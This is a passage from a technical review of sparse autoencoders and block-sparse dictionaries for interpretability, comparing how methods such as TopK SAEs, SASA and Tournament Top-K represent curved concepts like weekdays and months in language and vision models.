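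- With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best code is (0.607, 0.607), because the penalty shrinks each coefficient by 0.1. The error term is 0.010 and the penalty is 0.121, for a total of 0.131.
- After adding the diagonal itself as a third atom, the best code uses only that atom, with a coefficient of 0.9. The error term is 0.005 and the penalty is 0.090, for a total of 0.095.

The extra atom reduces the loss by 28%, even though the first two atoms already span the plane. The loss falls because one step along the diagonal is shorter than two steps along the axes combined.

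Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any direction in the subspace to a basis lowers the average loss, unless the direction is a basis atom or its opposite. They assume that the concept's values are spread evenly over the whole sphere of radius $t$, every code is optimal for the dictionary, and $\lambda<t/\sqrt d$. They also show that a dictionary made of a basis and duplicates of its atoms is unstable, because turning one duplicate slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss. Training can therefore turn duplicates into new directions.

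On a circle, the benefit of adding atoms shrinks quickly. With non-negative coefficients and exact reconstruction, the coefficients add up to 1.27 on average for four evenly spaced atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for sixteen. The sum cannot fall below 1, so further atoms barely reduce it.

This result does not cover TopK training, which limits the number of active atoms but does not penalise the size of their coefficients. The diagonal atom gives no advantage if two atoms with coefficients of either sign may be active. A TopK SAE may still split concepts, because all the concepts in a hidden state share one limit on active atoms. For example, a hidden state that contained 40 independent two-dimensional concepts would need 80 atoms for exact reconstruction, more than a limit of 64 allows.

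Dalili and Mahdavi observed the effect of a tight budget in synthetic data. Each vector was a sum of four concepts from a list of 256, with dimensions from 1 to 16, and the TopK SAEs had 4,096 atoms. To measure splitting, they counted the atoms that supplied 90% of the SAE's activity in a concept's subspace. With 64 active atoms, the count was about two per dimension, or 32 for a 16-dimensional concept. We would expect this count if the SAE learned a pair of opposite atoms for each axis, since its coefficients can't be negative.

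With 32 active atoms, the atom count stayed at 8 for four-dimensional concepts but rose to 647 for 16-dimensional ones. Despite the additional atoms, the SAE explained only 47% of the variance in the 16-dimensional concepts' subspaces, down from 93%.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold that lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace.

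| Regime | Size of the group of atoms | Which atoms are active | Example for a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most $k$ | The same atoms everywhere on the manifold | Two atoms along the axes, both active at every point |
| Shattering | Much larger than $k$ | Almost separate sets in different places | Sixteen atoms, each active alone on its own arc |
| Dilution | Much larger than $k$ | Overlapping sets that change gradually | Sixteen atoms, with the nearest five active at any point |

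Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. All three regimes can reconstruct the manifold well, so a low reconstruction error does not show which one an SAE is in. But in a diluted representation, no single atom has an obvious meaning, and several atoms serve the same function at every point.

A sparse dictionary can provably capture a manifold if the reconstruction error is low, some group of $k$ atoms spans the manifold's subspace, and the dictionary's coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$. The theorem assumes an ideal search for the code, not a trained encoder. For a circle, $k = 2$, so the coherence must be below $1/3$. Sixteen atoms spaced evenly around the circle are 22.5° apart, which gives neighbours an inner product of 0.92, so a dictionary that already tiles the circle this way fails the condition.

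A strict limit of $k$ atoms is also hard for a real SAE to meet. With non-negative coefficients, even an ideal SAE needs at least three atoms to reconstruct a circle around the origin, unless the SAE's bias shifts the circle away from the origin.

### A benchmark with known manifolds

To find out when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark from eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments). They made six versions of each, for a total of 48 manifolds, and placed them in randomly chosen subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus very little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms.

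An SAE has captured a manifold if a small number $k$ of atoms can recover nearly all of the manifold's contribution on inputs where it is active. The test selects the $k$ atoms whose directions best fit that contribution, sets all other coefficients to zero, and measures how much of the contribution remains.

This score was highest with about four active atoms and fell with fewer or more. Smaller budgets shattered the manifolds across atoms that unrelated manifolds also used. High budgets caused dilution, in which many redundant atoms were active for each point.

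The optimum of about four active atoms is too few for full capture, because the four manifolds in a typical sum have 10.5 dimensions between them and four atoms cannot rebuild that sum exactly. A different measure, based on which atoms are active together, separated the manifolds most cleanly with 8 to 16 active atoms, a range that includes 10.5. The best number of active atoms therefore depends on the measure, and in real text it would also vary from one hidden state to the next.

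The benchmark is probably easier than a language model. The subspaces of its 48 manifolds have 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available. This is not superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it, and a linear map could in principle separate all the manifolds.

### Years and weekdays in Llama

For the tests on real hidden states, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on 500 million tokens from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used five designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. JumpReLU keeps a coefficient only if it exceeds a learned threshold. BatchTopK limits the number of active atoms across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, as in the Matryoshka version of K-SVD. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

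None of the designs achieved compact capture. Averaged over manifolds and designs, explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded the manifold's dimension. The researchers conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. Non-negative coefficients would explain some of the extra atoms, but probably not all, since using a pair of opposite atoms for each axis would only double the number.

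When representing years, most SAEs had some atoms that were active for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Part of this pattern may come from the tokenizer, because Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits. "1997" becomes "199" and "7", and the hidden states came from the last token. An atom that responds to 1987, 1997 and 2007 may therefore be detecting the token "7", which would be a discrete feature rather than a piece of a curve.

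Weekday atoms were more specialised. Different atoms responded most strongly to different days, much like the seven atoms in the earlier example of a week arranged in a circle.

SAEs also differ in how they divide the same manifold. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs, the atoms' directions matched only weakly, but the codes for points on a given manifold were strongly aligned. They suggest that retraining an SAE often gives different features because many sets of atoms can tile the same curve equally well.

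Dalili and Mahdavi found similar splitting in an existing SAE for Mistral 7B, where 77 atoms responded selectively to month names. Twelve of them dominated different parts of the ring of months, but they accounted for only 28% of the 77 atoms' total activity.

Their wider evidence of redundancy is less convincing. They grouped similar atoms into clusters and divided each cluster's size by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral and 2.18 for GPT-2, but the ratio can exceed 1 without redundancy. Six atoms at right angles to one another vary equally along five principal components, and four of these explain 80% of the variance, so the ratio is 1.5.

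### The geometry each design assumes

How an SAE divides a manifold depends partly on how it selects active atoms. In a ReLU SAE, an atom is active where $w\cdot x+b>0$, which is one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, an atom is active if its score is among the $k$ highest. Without offsets, doubling the length of a hidden state doubles every score without changing their order, so each atom is active in a wedge that starts at the origin. These shapes explain why Hindupur and colleagues found that the two designs suit different concepts.

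Bhalla and colleagues saw both patterns for the weekdays. They sampled points from the space of the top three principal components and coloured each point by its most active atom. The TopK SAE separated the days by angle, into wedges, while the L1 SAE separated them with flat boundaries. Wedges suit days arranged in a ring around the origin because each wedge can hold one day.

Another kind of dictionary treats its atoms as points instead of directions. Its coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1, so every reconstruction is a weighted average of these points. This works well for hidden states that lie along one curve, but it fails when each hidden state is a sum of points from several curves. If every hidden state contained a weekday and a month, the dictionary would need atoms near particular combinations, such as a Tuesday in March, and the number of atoms would multiply as the number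 of Rumbelow's cells did.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this for two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces. If the second manifold is at least $\delta$ from the origin and the landmarks fit the sums to within $\varepsilon$, every landmark is at least $\delta-\varepsilon$ from the first manifold.

### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If an SAE has spread a concept over many atoms, one can try to reassemble it by clustering atoms that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues found the days, months and years in GPT-2 this way. However, atoms that belong together may not be similar, since two atoms that capture a circle may be at right angles, and atoms that tile opposite sides of it point in opposite directions. Clustering can still work on a finely tiled circle, because a chain of similar neighbours links the opposite sides.

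Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which atoms are active on the same inputs. They set $s_i=1$ if atom $i$ is active and $s_i=-1$ if it is not, and fit an **Ising model**, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active overall. Given the state of all the other atoms, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if atoms $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither gives further information about the other.

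With only two atoms, the coupling has a simple formula:

$$J=\tfrac14\log\frac{p_{\text{both}}\;p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{only first}}\;p_{\text{only second}}}.$$

Suppose two atoms are each active on 100 of 1,000 hidden states. If they are active together on 90 states, $J$ is 1.67. If they are active together on 10, the average for independent atoms, $J$ is 0, and if on only 5, it is −0.20.

Capture gives mostly positive couplings, shattering gives mostly negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. The method therefore looks for groups of atoms with strong couplings of either sign. It then checks each group with PCA and keeps those whose codes vary mainly in a few dimensions.

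The researchers compared ways of measuring similarity on nine atoms, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, but the similarity of the atoms' directions did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, worked about as well as the Ising model. Nine atoms are too few to show whether the Ising model is worth its added complexity.

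The Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied without labels to a BatchTopK SAE for Llama. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. Finding known concepts without labels is good evidence that the method can work, but it does not show how many manifolds the method misses.

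Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless consider this kind of recovery unreliable, "a workaround, not a solution". Many atoms respond to more than one concept, which blurs the couplings, and the groups can only be as clear as the tiling that produced them. Dilution, the regime they find in real SAEs, is the worst case because its mixed couplings do not form well-defined groups. They would prefer a method that learns geometric objects directly, as dictionaries built from subspaces attempt to do.

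Negative couplings can also arise without tiling. For example, atoms for French and for computer code are rarely active together, but they do not form a curve. Exclusion is hard to detect between rare atoms. If two atoms are each active on 0.1% of hidden states, they would overlap on only about one in a million if they were independent, so finding no overlap in a million hidden states would not show that they exclude each other.

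### Can manifolds use up a large dictionary?

A few dozen atoms for the weekdays would make little difference to an SAE with millions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether common manifolds could take so many atoms that the SAE misses rarer concepts. They treat training as a problem of allocation. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and its loss with $n_i$ atoms is $L_i(n_i)$, the SAE has to minimise

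$$\sum_i p_iL_i(n_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i n_i=N.$$

Michaud and colleagues' model assumes that features lie in perpendicular subspaces and that each atom represents only one feature. If each feature is a single direction, it needs one atom, and an SAE with $N$ atoms learns the $N$ most common features. If a feature is a manifold, extra atoms may keep reducing its loss. The model assumes that the loss on the $i$-th most common feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of atoms representing it, and that the feature's probability falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

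The best allocation gives every feature atoms until one more would bring the same benefit everywhere, which makes $n_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If $\beta>\alpha$, the loss on each manifold falls quickly, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$.
- If $\beta<\alpha$, the most common manifolds keep absorbing atoms, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

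With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, an SAE with ten times as many atoms would find only 6.3 times as many features. A single manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for real models, but the earlier figures for the circle give a rough idea of $\beta$. The average sum of coefficients exceeds its minimum by 0.055 with eight atoms and 0.013 with sixteen, so doubling the atoms cuts the excess to about a quarter, which corresponds to $\beta=2$. For a sphere whose surface has dimension $D$, the same reasoning gives $\beta\approx2/D$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, only manifolds of more than four dimensions would take up most of the atoms. This estimate assumes ideal codes and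 a small L1 penalty, but it suggests that weekdays and years are unlikely to fill a large dictionary.

The frequencies of concepts support the same conclusion. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs learned concepts roughly in order of frequency, and those frequencies approximately followed Zipf's law. Under that law, the second most common concept occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. This would put $\alpha$ near zero, below any plausible $\beta$.

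In experiments on toy manifolds, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty tiled a circle, and the loss kept falling slightly until they had dozens of atoms. Some other manifolds could take many thousands of atoms. But when the points' distance from the origin also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile the manifold and the loss levelled off early. Real concepts may be closer to this case, since Engels and colleagues found clusters shaped more like cones than circles. Yet the SAEs for Llama did tile their manifolds, so variation in distance does not always prevent tiling.

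If an SAE tiled a manifold with very many atoms, neighbouring atoms would point in almost the same direction. A thousand atoms spread evenly around a circle would be 0.36° apart, so each would have a cosine similarity of 0.99998 with its neighbours. Michaud and colleagues measured how similar each atom is to its nearest neighbour in SAEs for language and vision models. They found some differences between the two kinds of model, but could not tell whether either kind of SAE uses many of its atoms to tile manifolds.

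## Do dictionaries built from subspaces do better?

Dictionaries built from subspaces do better on synthetic data because one block of atoms can often recover a whole curved concept that an ordinary SAE breaks into pieces. In the most detailed test on language models so far, blocks kept related concepts together better than SAE atoms did but reconstructed hidden states less accurately. Training can still split a concept between two blocks, and no method yet reliably learns how many dimensions each concept needs.

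### Choosing blocks by length

A block dictionary sorts its atoms into fixed groups, called blocks, before training. For each hidden state, an encoder computes a coefficient for every atom. Each block's score is the length of its coefficient vector. The dictionary leaves the coefficients in the $k$ highest-scoring blocks unchanged and sets all others to zero.

Suppose six perpendicular atoms of length 1 form three blocks of two, and two blocks may be active.

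| Block | Coefficients | Length | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3.16 | Yes |
| B | (2, −2) | 2.83 | Yes |
| C | (2.5, 0) | 2.50 | No |

Dropping block C leaves a squared error of $2.5^2=6.25$. An ordinary dictionary that kept the four coefficients with the largest absolute values would keep the 2.5 and drop the 1, leaving a squared error of 1. The block dictionary has only three ways to choose two blocks, compared with 15 ways to choose four individual atoms, so it tends to reconstruct less accurately for the same number of active coefficients.

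The reconstruction adds a point from A's plane to a point from B's plane. Like Eldar and Mishali's model, block sparsity therefore represents a vector as a sum of points from subspaces and does not divide the space into regions. Fel and colleagues tested the difference on synthetic sums of shapes. The mixture of factor analyzers, which treats each vector as coming from one region, recovered 38% of each shape's variance. Adding its regions' contributions instead of averaging them raised this to 88%.

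Coefficients inside a block can be negative, as in block B. A ReLU would set negative coefficients to zero, confining a two-atom block to a quarter of its plane. The length of a block's coefficient vector is a suitable score because rotating the block's perpendicular atoms within their subspace changes the individual coefficients but not the length.

Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from a simple probability model. Each block is active with probability $\pi$, and its coefficients are then spread evenly over a ball $B_R$ of radius $R$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimises

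$$\tfrac12\lVert x-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\,(\text{number of active blocks}),\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\right).$$

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so they propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers:

- The Vanilla version learns its encoder and dictionary separately and keeps the $k$ longest blocks.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest blocks, but the atoms within each block must be perpendicular and of length 1. The dictionary doubles as the encoder, apart from one learned scale.
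- The Group Lasso version has no fixed $k$. It shortens every block by a learned threshold and switches off blocks that are shorter than the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the block (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to length 4 and becomes (2.4, 3.2).

### A benchmark of 128 known shapes

To measure recovery, Fel and colleagues placed 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was a sum of points from a few shapes. The shapes' subspaces have about 237 dimensions in total, more than the space itself, so the shapes are in superposition, unlike the 48 manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues used.

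Each shape's score is the share of its variance that the best-matching block reconstructs. The three block versions averaged 0.93 to 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99, while single atoms of a TopK SAE averaged 0.53.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, independently tested the Grassmannian version on similar data. Each of their 300,000 samples was a sum of four shapes. The dictionary had 256 blocks of three atoms, with four blocks active. They compared it with an SAE of the same size and also tried two ways of grouping the SAE's atoms after training, based on when the atoms were active.

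| Method | Mean recovery, independent shapes | Mean recovery, correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE atoms, best later grouping | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SAE atoms, other grouping | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Single SAE atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The comparison with single atoms is unfair because one atom cannot reconstruct a circle, however well the SAE works. The grouped atoms are a fairer baseline, and blocks beat them by 0.12. The lead grows to 0.18 when some shapes tend to occur together, since grouping atoms by their activity can combine two such shapes into one group. The blocks are defined before training, and their scores did not change.

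These conditions favoured blocks, because the number of active blocks equalled the number of shapes in each sample and three atoms were enough for every shape. Even so, recovery was well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues report on a very similar benchmark, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the dictionary is trained.

### Why blocks still split concepts

Much of the loss in recovery comes from shapes that split between two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the dictionary from ten random starts. Each shape ended up in a single block in at least one run, but many of the curved ones split in others. Shapes still split with 128 blocks, exactly one per shape, and with 512. When eight blocks could be active instead of four, every shape split.

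The two blocks usually cover nearly perpendicular parts of the whole shape, unlike SAE atoms that tile a curve. In a helix, for example, one block might represent the circular motion and the other the height.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same shape at around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces grew more similar until they overlapped about twice as much as expected by chance, then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular. The researchers suggest that both blocks first learn the shape's strongest directions, and that each then improves only on the samples for which it is active, which reinforces any differences between them. They say they don't fully understand the process, since two complementary blocks would reconstruct the shape best by being active together, and the limit of four discourages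 that.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the dictionary selects blocks:

1. It considers the blocks in order of length, starting with the longest.
2. If a block overlaps an already accepted block by more than 0.1, the dictionary skips it and records a win for the accepted block. Otherwise it accepts the block.
3. It stops once it has accepted $k$ blocks.
4. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever they compete.

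For example, suppose blocks A, B and C have lengths 5, 4 and 3, and two blocks may be active. B overlaps A by 0.2, and C overlaps neither. The ordinary rule would choose A and B, but the tournament chooses A and C. Because A and B can no longer share a shape, each has to learn the whole shape. They become more alike until their overlap passes 0.5, and then one of them drops out. The tournament begins only after about 16 passes through the data, because many pairs that overlap at first later learn different shapes.

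On the correlated data, the tournament raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. This 0.77 is a proportion of manifolds, not the mean recovery in the table above. The rule relies on different concepts having little overlap, which is likely for shapes placed at random. If two concepts in a real model shared a direction and often occurred together, the rule would wrongly stop their blocks from being active at the same time.

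### Results on image models

Fel and colleagues applied blocks mainly to DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that produces a vector for each small patch of an image. They measured how many bits it takes to describe such a vector to a fixed accuracy. The total covers the list of active blocks, their coefficients, the remaining error and a small share of the dictionary.

Using blocks can greatly shorten the list of active elements. If each block has four atoms, a dictionary of 4,096 blocks with 8 active has as many atoms and active coefficients as a dictionary of 16,384 atoms with 32 active, but naming the active blocks takes about 81 bits, while naming the active atoms takes about 330. In the published curves, however, the number of blocks stays the same as the blocks get larger, so the list takes the same number of bits at every block size, and the savings must come from lower reconstruction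 error.

The Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four atoms. The best block size for the Vanilla version was one, two or three, so blocks did not help in every setting. The paper claims they help in all three versions.

The clearest result about a single concept comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which earlier researchers had found neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. One block of 16 atoms responded to curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a loop that wound around once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. The three planes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. When the researchers fed the same block a plain circle with added noise, the second and third planes each accounted for only 0.04%, so the block had not created the extra windings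 itself.

They also found a block in DINOv3 whose length followed the amount of sunlight on twelve computer-generated objects, whatever the object. This is good evidence that the block represents lighting, but weak evidence that blocks are necessary, because length is a single number and one SAE atom might track the light just as well. In SDXL, an image generator, changing the coefficients within a block produced different pretzels or hats. They showed this with example images and did not measure how it compares with SAE steering.

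Splitting also occurs in real image models. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and found that most concepts were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a concept.

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses labelled images to try to prevent splitting. It initializes each object category's block with the strongest directions in image patches that show the object. After a period of ordinary training, it adds two goals. One chosen block per category must reconstruct the difference between the object and its background, and a block's length must indicate which patches contain the object.

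The study used DINOv3 and gave every method 75 blocks for 75 object categories. A GPT model, which wasn't told which method had produced each block, judged whether images that strongly activated the same block shared something specific, such as an object part or a material. The average scores were 93.4% for GGF, 83.4% for SLiCS (another supervised method), and 67.9% for Vanilla blocks trained with the same object losses. Since the Vanilla blocks had the same labels, GGF's lead over them must come from its starting directions and the way it adjusts the weights of its goals during training.

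GGF also helped with categories whose labels it had not used. With one block per category, it detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59.2% for the supervised Vanilla blocks, both at a false-positive rate of about 5%. Labels can improve how blocks organise concepts, but the comparison does not show that blocks can find concepts nobody has labelled.

### SASA and its recovery theorem

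None of these image results carries over automatically to text. Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that plain blocks would be a poor match for language. The main evidence on language models comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, whose subspace-aware SAE (SASA) also keeps the longest blocks but adds a penalty on their rank:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_g\lVert D_gE_g\rVert_*.$$

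Here $E_g$ computes the coefficients of block $g$ and $D_g$ contains its atoms, so $D_gE_g$ maps a hidden state to the block's contribution. The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the map's singular values, which measure how much it scales each direction. The penalty shrinks all these values and can reduce the small ones to zero, leaving a block that uses fewer dimensions.

The penalty also discourages splitting a concept across blocks. Suppose a concept is a circle of radius 1, only one block may be active at a time, and $\lambda=0.1$. With a single block, the lowest possible total loss is 0.19, reached by reconstructing every point at 90% of its length. If two blocks share the circle, with one reconstructing the points nearer the horizontal axis and the other reconstructing the rest, the lowest possible loss rises to 0.33, because each block is penalised separately for transmitting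 both directions. Without the penalty, both arrangements could reconstruct the circle perfectly, so their lowest losses would be equal.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for a concept spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace. If each block has at least $d$ atoms, only one block may be active per input, and $0<\lambda<t^2/d$, then every solution with the lowest loss uses the same block for almost all inputs. That block's map spans exactly the concept's subspace.

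The theorem covers only one concept at a time. Hidden states contain many at once, and Dalili and Mahdavi have not proved that the encoder selects the right blocks in that case. The theorem also does not show that training reaches the lowest loss, which matters because the blocks in the synthetic tests seemed to get stuck early.

### GPT-2 and Mistral-7B

The main GPT-2 experiment used layer 7 and 300 million tokens. SASA had 4,096 blocks of six atoms with 20 blocks active, and the SAEs had the same totals of 24,576 atoms and 120 active coefficients. The CE score measures how well the model predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its hidden states. It is 100% for the original hidden states and 0% for vectors of zeros.

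Absorption occurs when the atom for a general concept, such as "starts with S", stays weak or inactive on some words and other atoms represent the concept instead. The benchmark tests for absorption on first letters, and Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten families, such as months, countries and colours. The last column shows how well a short description predicts when an atom or block is active.

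| Method | CE score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Description accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA had about half the absorption of the best SAE, but it lost 1.3% of the model's predictive performance, three to four times as much as the SAEs. Its blocks were also harder to describe, perhaps because each one combines several related concepts. A classifier trying to identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, reached 86.2% accuracy from the coefficients of one SASA block and 68.9% from up to six atoms of the best SAE.

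The family scores favour SASA somewhat, because they treat six SASA atoms as one unit but score each SAE atom separately. The first-letter test scores single coefficients for every method, and which method does best on it depends on the setting. With 60 active coefficients, BatchTopK had 9.1% absorption and SASA had 10.7%.

Comparing methods at equal reconstruction quality changes the result too. This comparison is possible because Dalili and Mahdavi also trained smaller dictionaries of 12,288 atoms at several sparsity levels.

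| Method | Active coefficients | CE score | Family absorption | Accuracy on family members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 30 | 98.7% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| SASA | 120 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% |
| TopK SAE | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| SASA | 240 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |

SASA needs about four times as many active coefficients to match the SAE's reconstruction. SASA does much better at the lower level of reconstruction quality. At the higher level, its accuracy is only two percentage points above the SAE's, and the difference in absorption is within the variation between training runs.

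On Mistral-7B, SASA had a better CE score than an existing ReLU SAE (95.1% against 94.1%), with half as many atoms and half as much training data. It also had less first-letter absorption (25.9% against 66.1%). The two dictionaries differ in design, size, sparsity and training, so these gains may not all come from the blocks.

The best example of a curved concept held in one block also comes from Mistral. Eight SASA blocks responded selectively to month names, and two of them supplied 67% of the activity. In the Mistral SAE described earlier, the twelve dominant month atoms supplied only 28%. In the main SASA block, the average positions of the months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

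A similar circle in GPT-2 is weaker evidence, because the researchers fitted the projection to evenly spaced calendar positions. A linear fit from six coefficients would explain about 55% of the variance in the twelve positions even if the months were arranged at random.

Dalili and Mahdavi then changed Mistral's hidden states on prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the weekday block's subspace at "Monday" lowered the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. In the same test with month names, the total probability fell from 86.1% to 40.9%.

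They also replaced the weekday with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and added the weekday block's average vector to the hidden state at that noun. This raised the probability of weekday names from 5.0% to 52.0%, or to 80.1% when they doubled the vector. The model therefore responds to these subspaces, but the test does not show that the model uses the ring. The test counts all weekdays together, so it doesn't show whether moving from Monday's position on the ring to Thursday's would make the model answer "Thursday".

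### Can a method learn the dimension of each piece?

SASA's rank penalty is the most direct attempt. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on synthetic concepts of one to eight dimensions, using blocks of ten atoms. They estimated a block's dimension by counting how many singular values, largest first, it took for their squares to reach 90% of the total. For eight-dimensional concepts, the penalty lowered the average estimate from 8.1 to 7.9, which is nearly exact. For one-dimensional concepts, it lowered the average from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still far too high.

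A stronger penalty could remove more of the unnecessary directions, but it would also delete rare concepts. Consider a direction that has variance $m$ when its block is active, which happens for a share $p$ of inputs. Treating the block on its own, the loss is lowest when the block scales that direction by

$$1-\frac{\lambda}{2pm},$$

or by zero if this is negative. With $\lambda=0.01$, a block active on 10% of inputs loses a direction of variance 0.04, which may be only noise. But a block active on 0.1% of inputs loses a direction of variance 1, which could be its whole concept. One penalty for all blocks therefore confuses rarity with low dimension.

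Jerpelea and Ananthram instead gave their dictionary 128 blocks of one atom, 38 of two and 90 of three, hoping to match each shape with a block of the right size. When the dictionary selected the longest blocks, it used three-atom blocks for most of the lines. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size made it select one-atom blocks too often.

Chance alone could produce both results. If all coefficients were independent standard normal values, a three-atom block would be longer than 2 about 26% of the time and a one-atom block 5% of the time. After the division, these figures become 0.7% and 5%, which favors the one-atom block instead. Subtracting a penalty for each atom also failed, as did replacing the fixed number of active blocks with learned thresholds. A correct assignment would have had a lower loss than equal blocks, but once a block had come to represent a shape,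 moving that shape to another block would have raised the loss for a long time.

The probability model behind block sparsity does not give the right penalty either, because whether its penalty rises or falls with a block's dimension depends on the units chosen for the coefficients. With $\pi=0.01$ and $R=2$, its formula for $\lambda$ gives $6.0\sigma^2$ for a one-atom block and $8.1\sigma^2$ for a three-atom block. Measuring the same coefficients in units four times as large changes $R$ to 0.5, and the penalties become $4.6\sigma^2$ and $3.9\sigma^2$.

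One can also give every block plenty of atoms and count how many dimensions it uses. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that even blocks of 16 atoms used about three dimensions on average, and concluded that the model's concepts are roughly three-dimensional. They counted dimensions using the stable rank, which depends heavily on a block's strongest direction. Their other measure, the effective rank, gives more weight to weak directions and was about ten for the same Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks. If the strongest direction had variance 4 and the other fifteen had variance 1, the effective rank would be 14.2 and the stable rank at most 4.75. Neither measure distinguishes weaker directions that belong to the concept from those that come from noise or other concepts.
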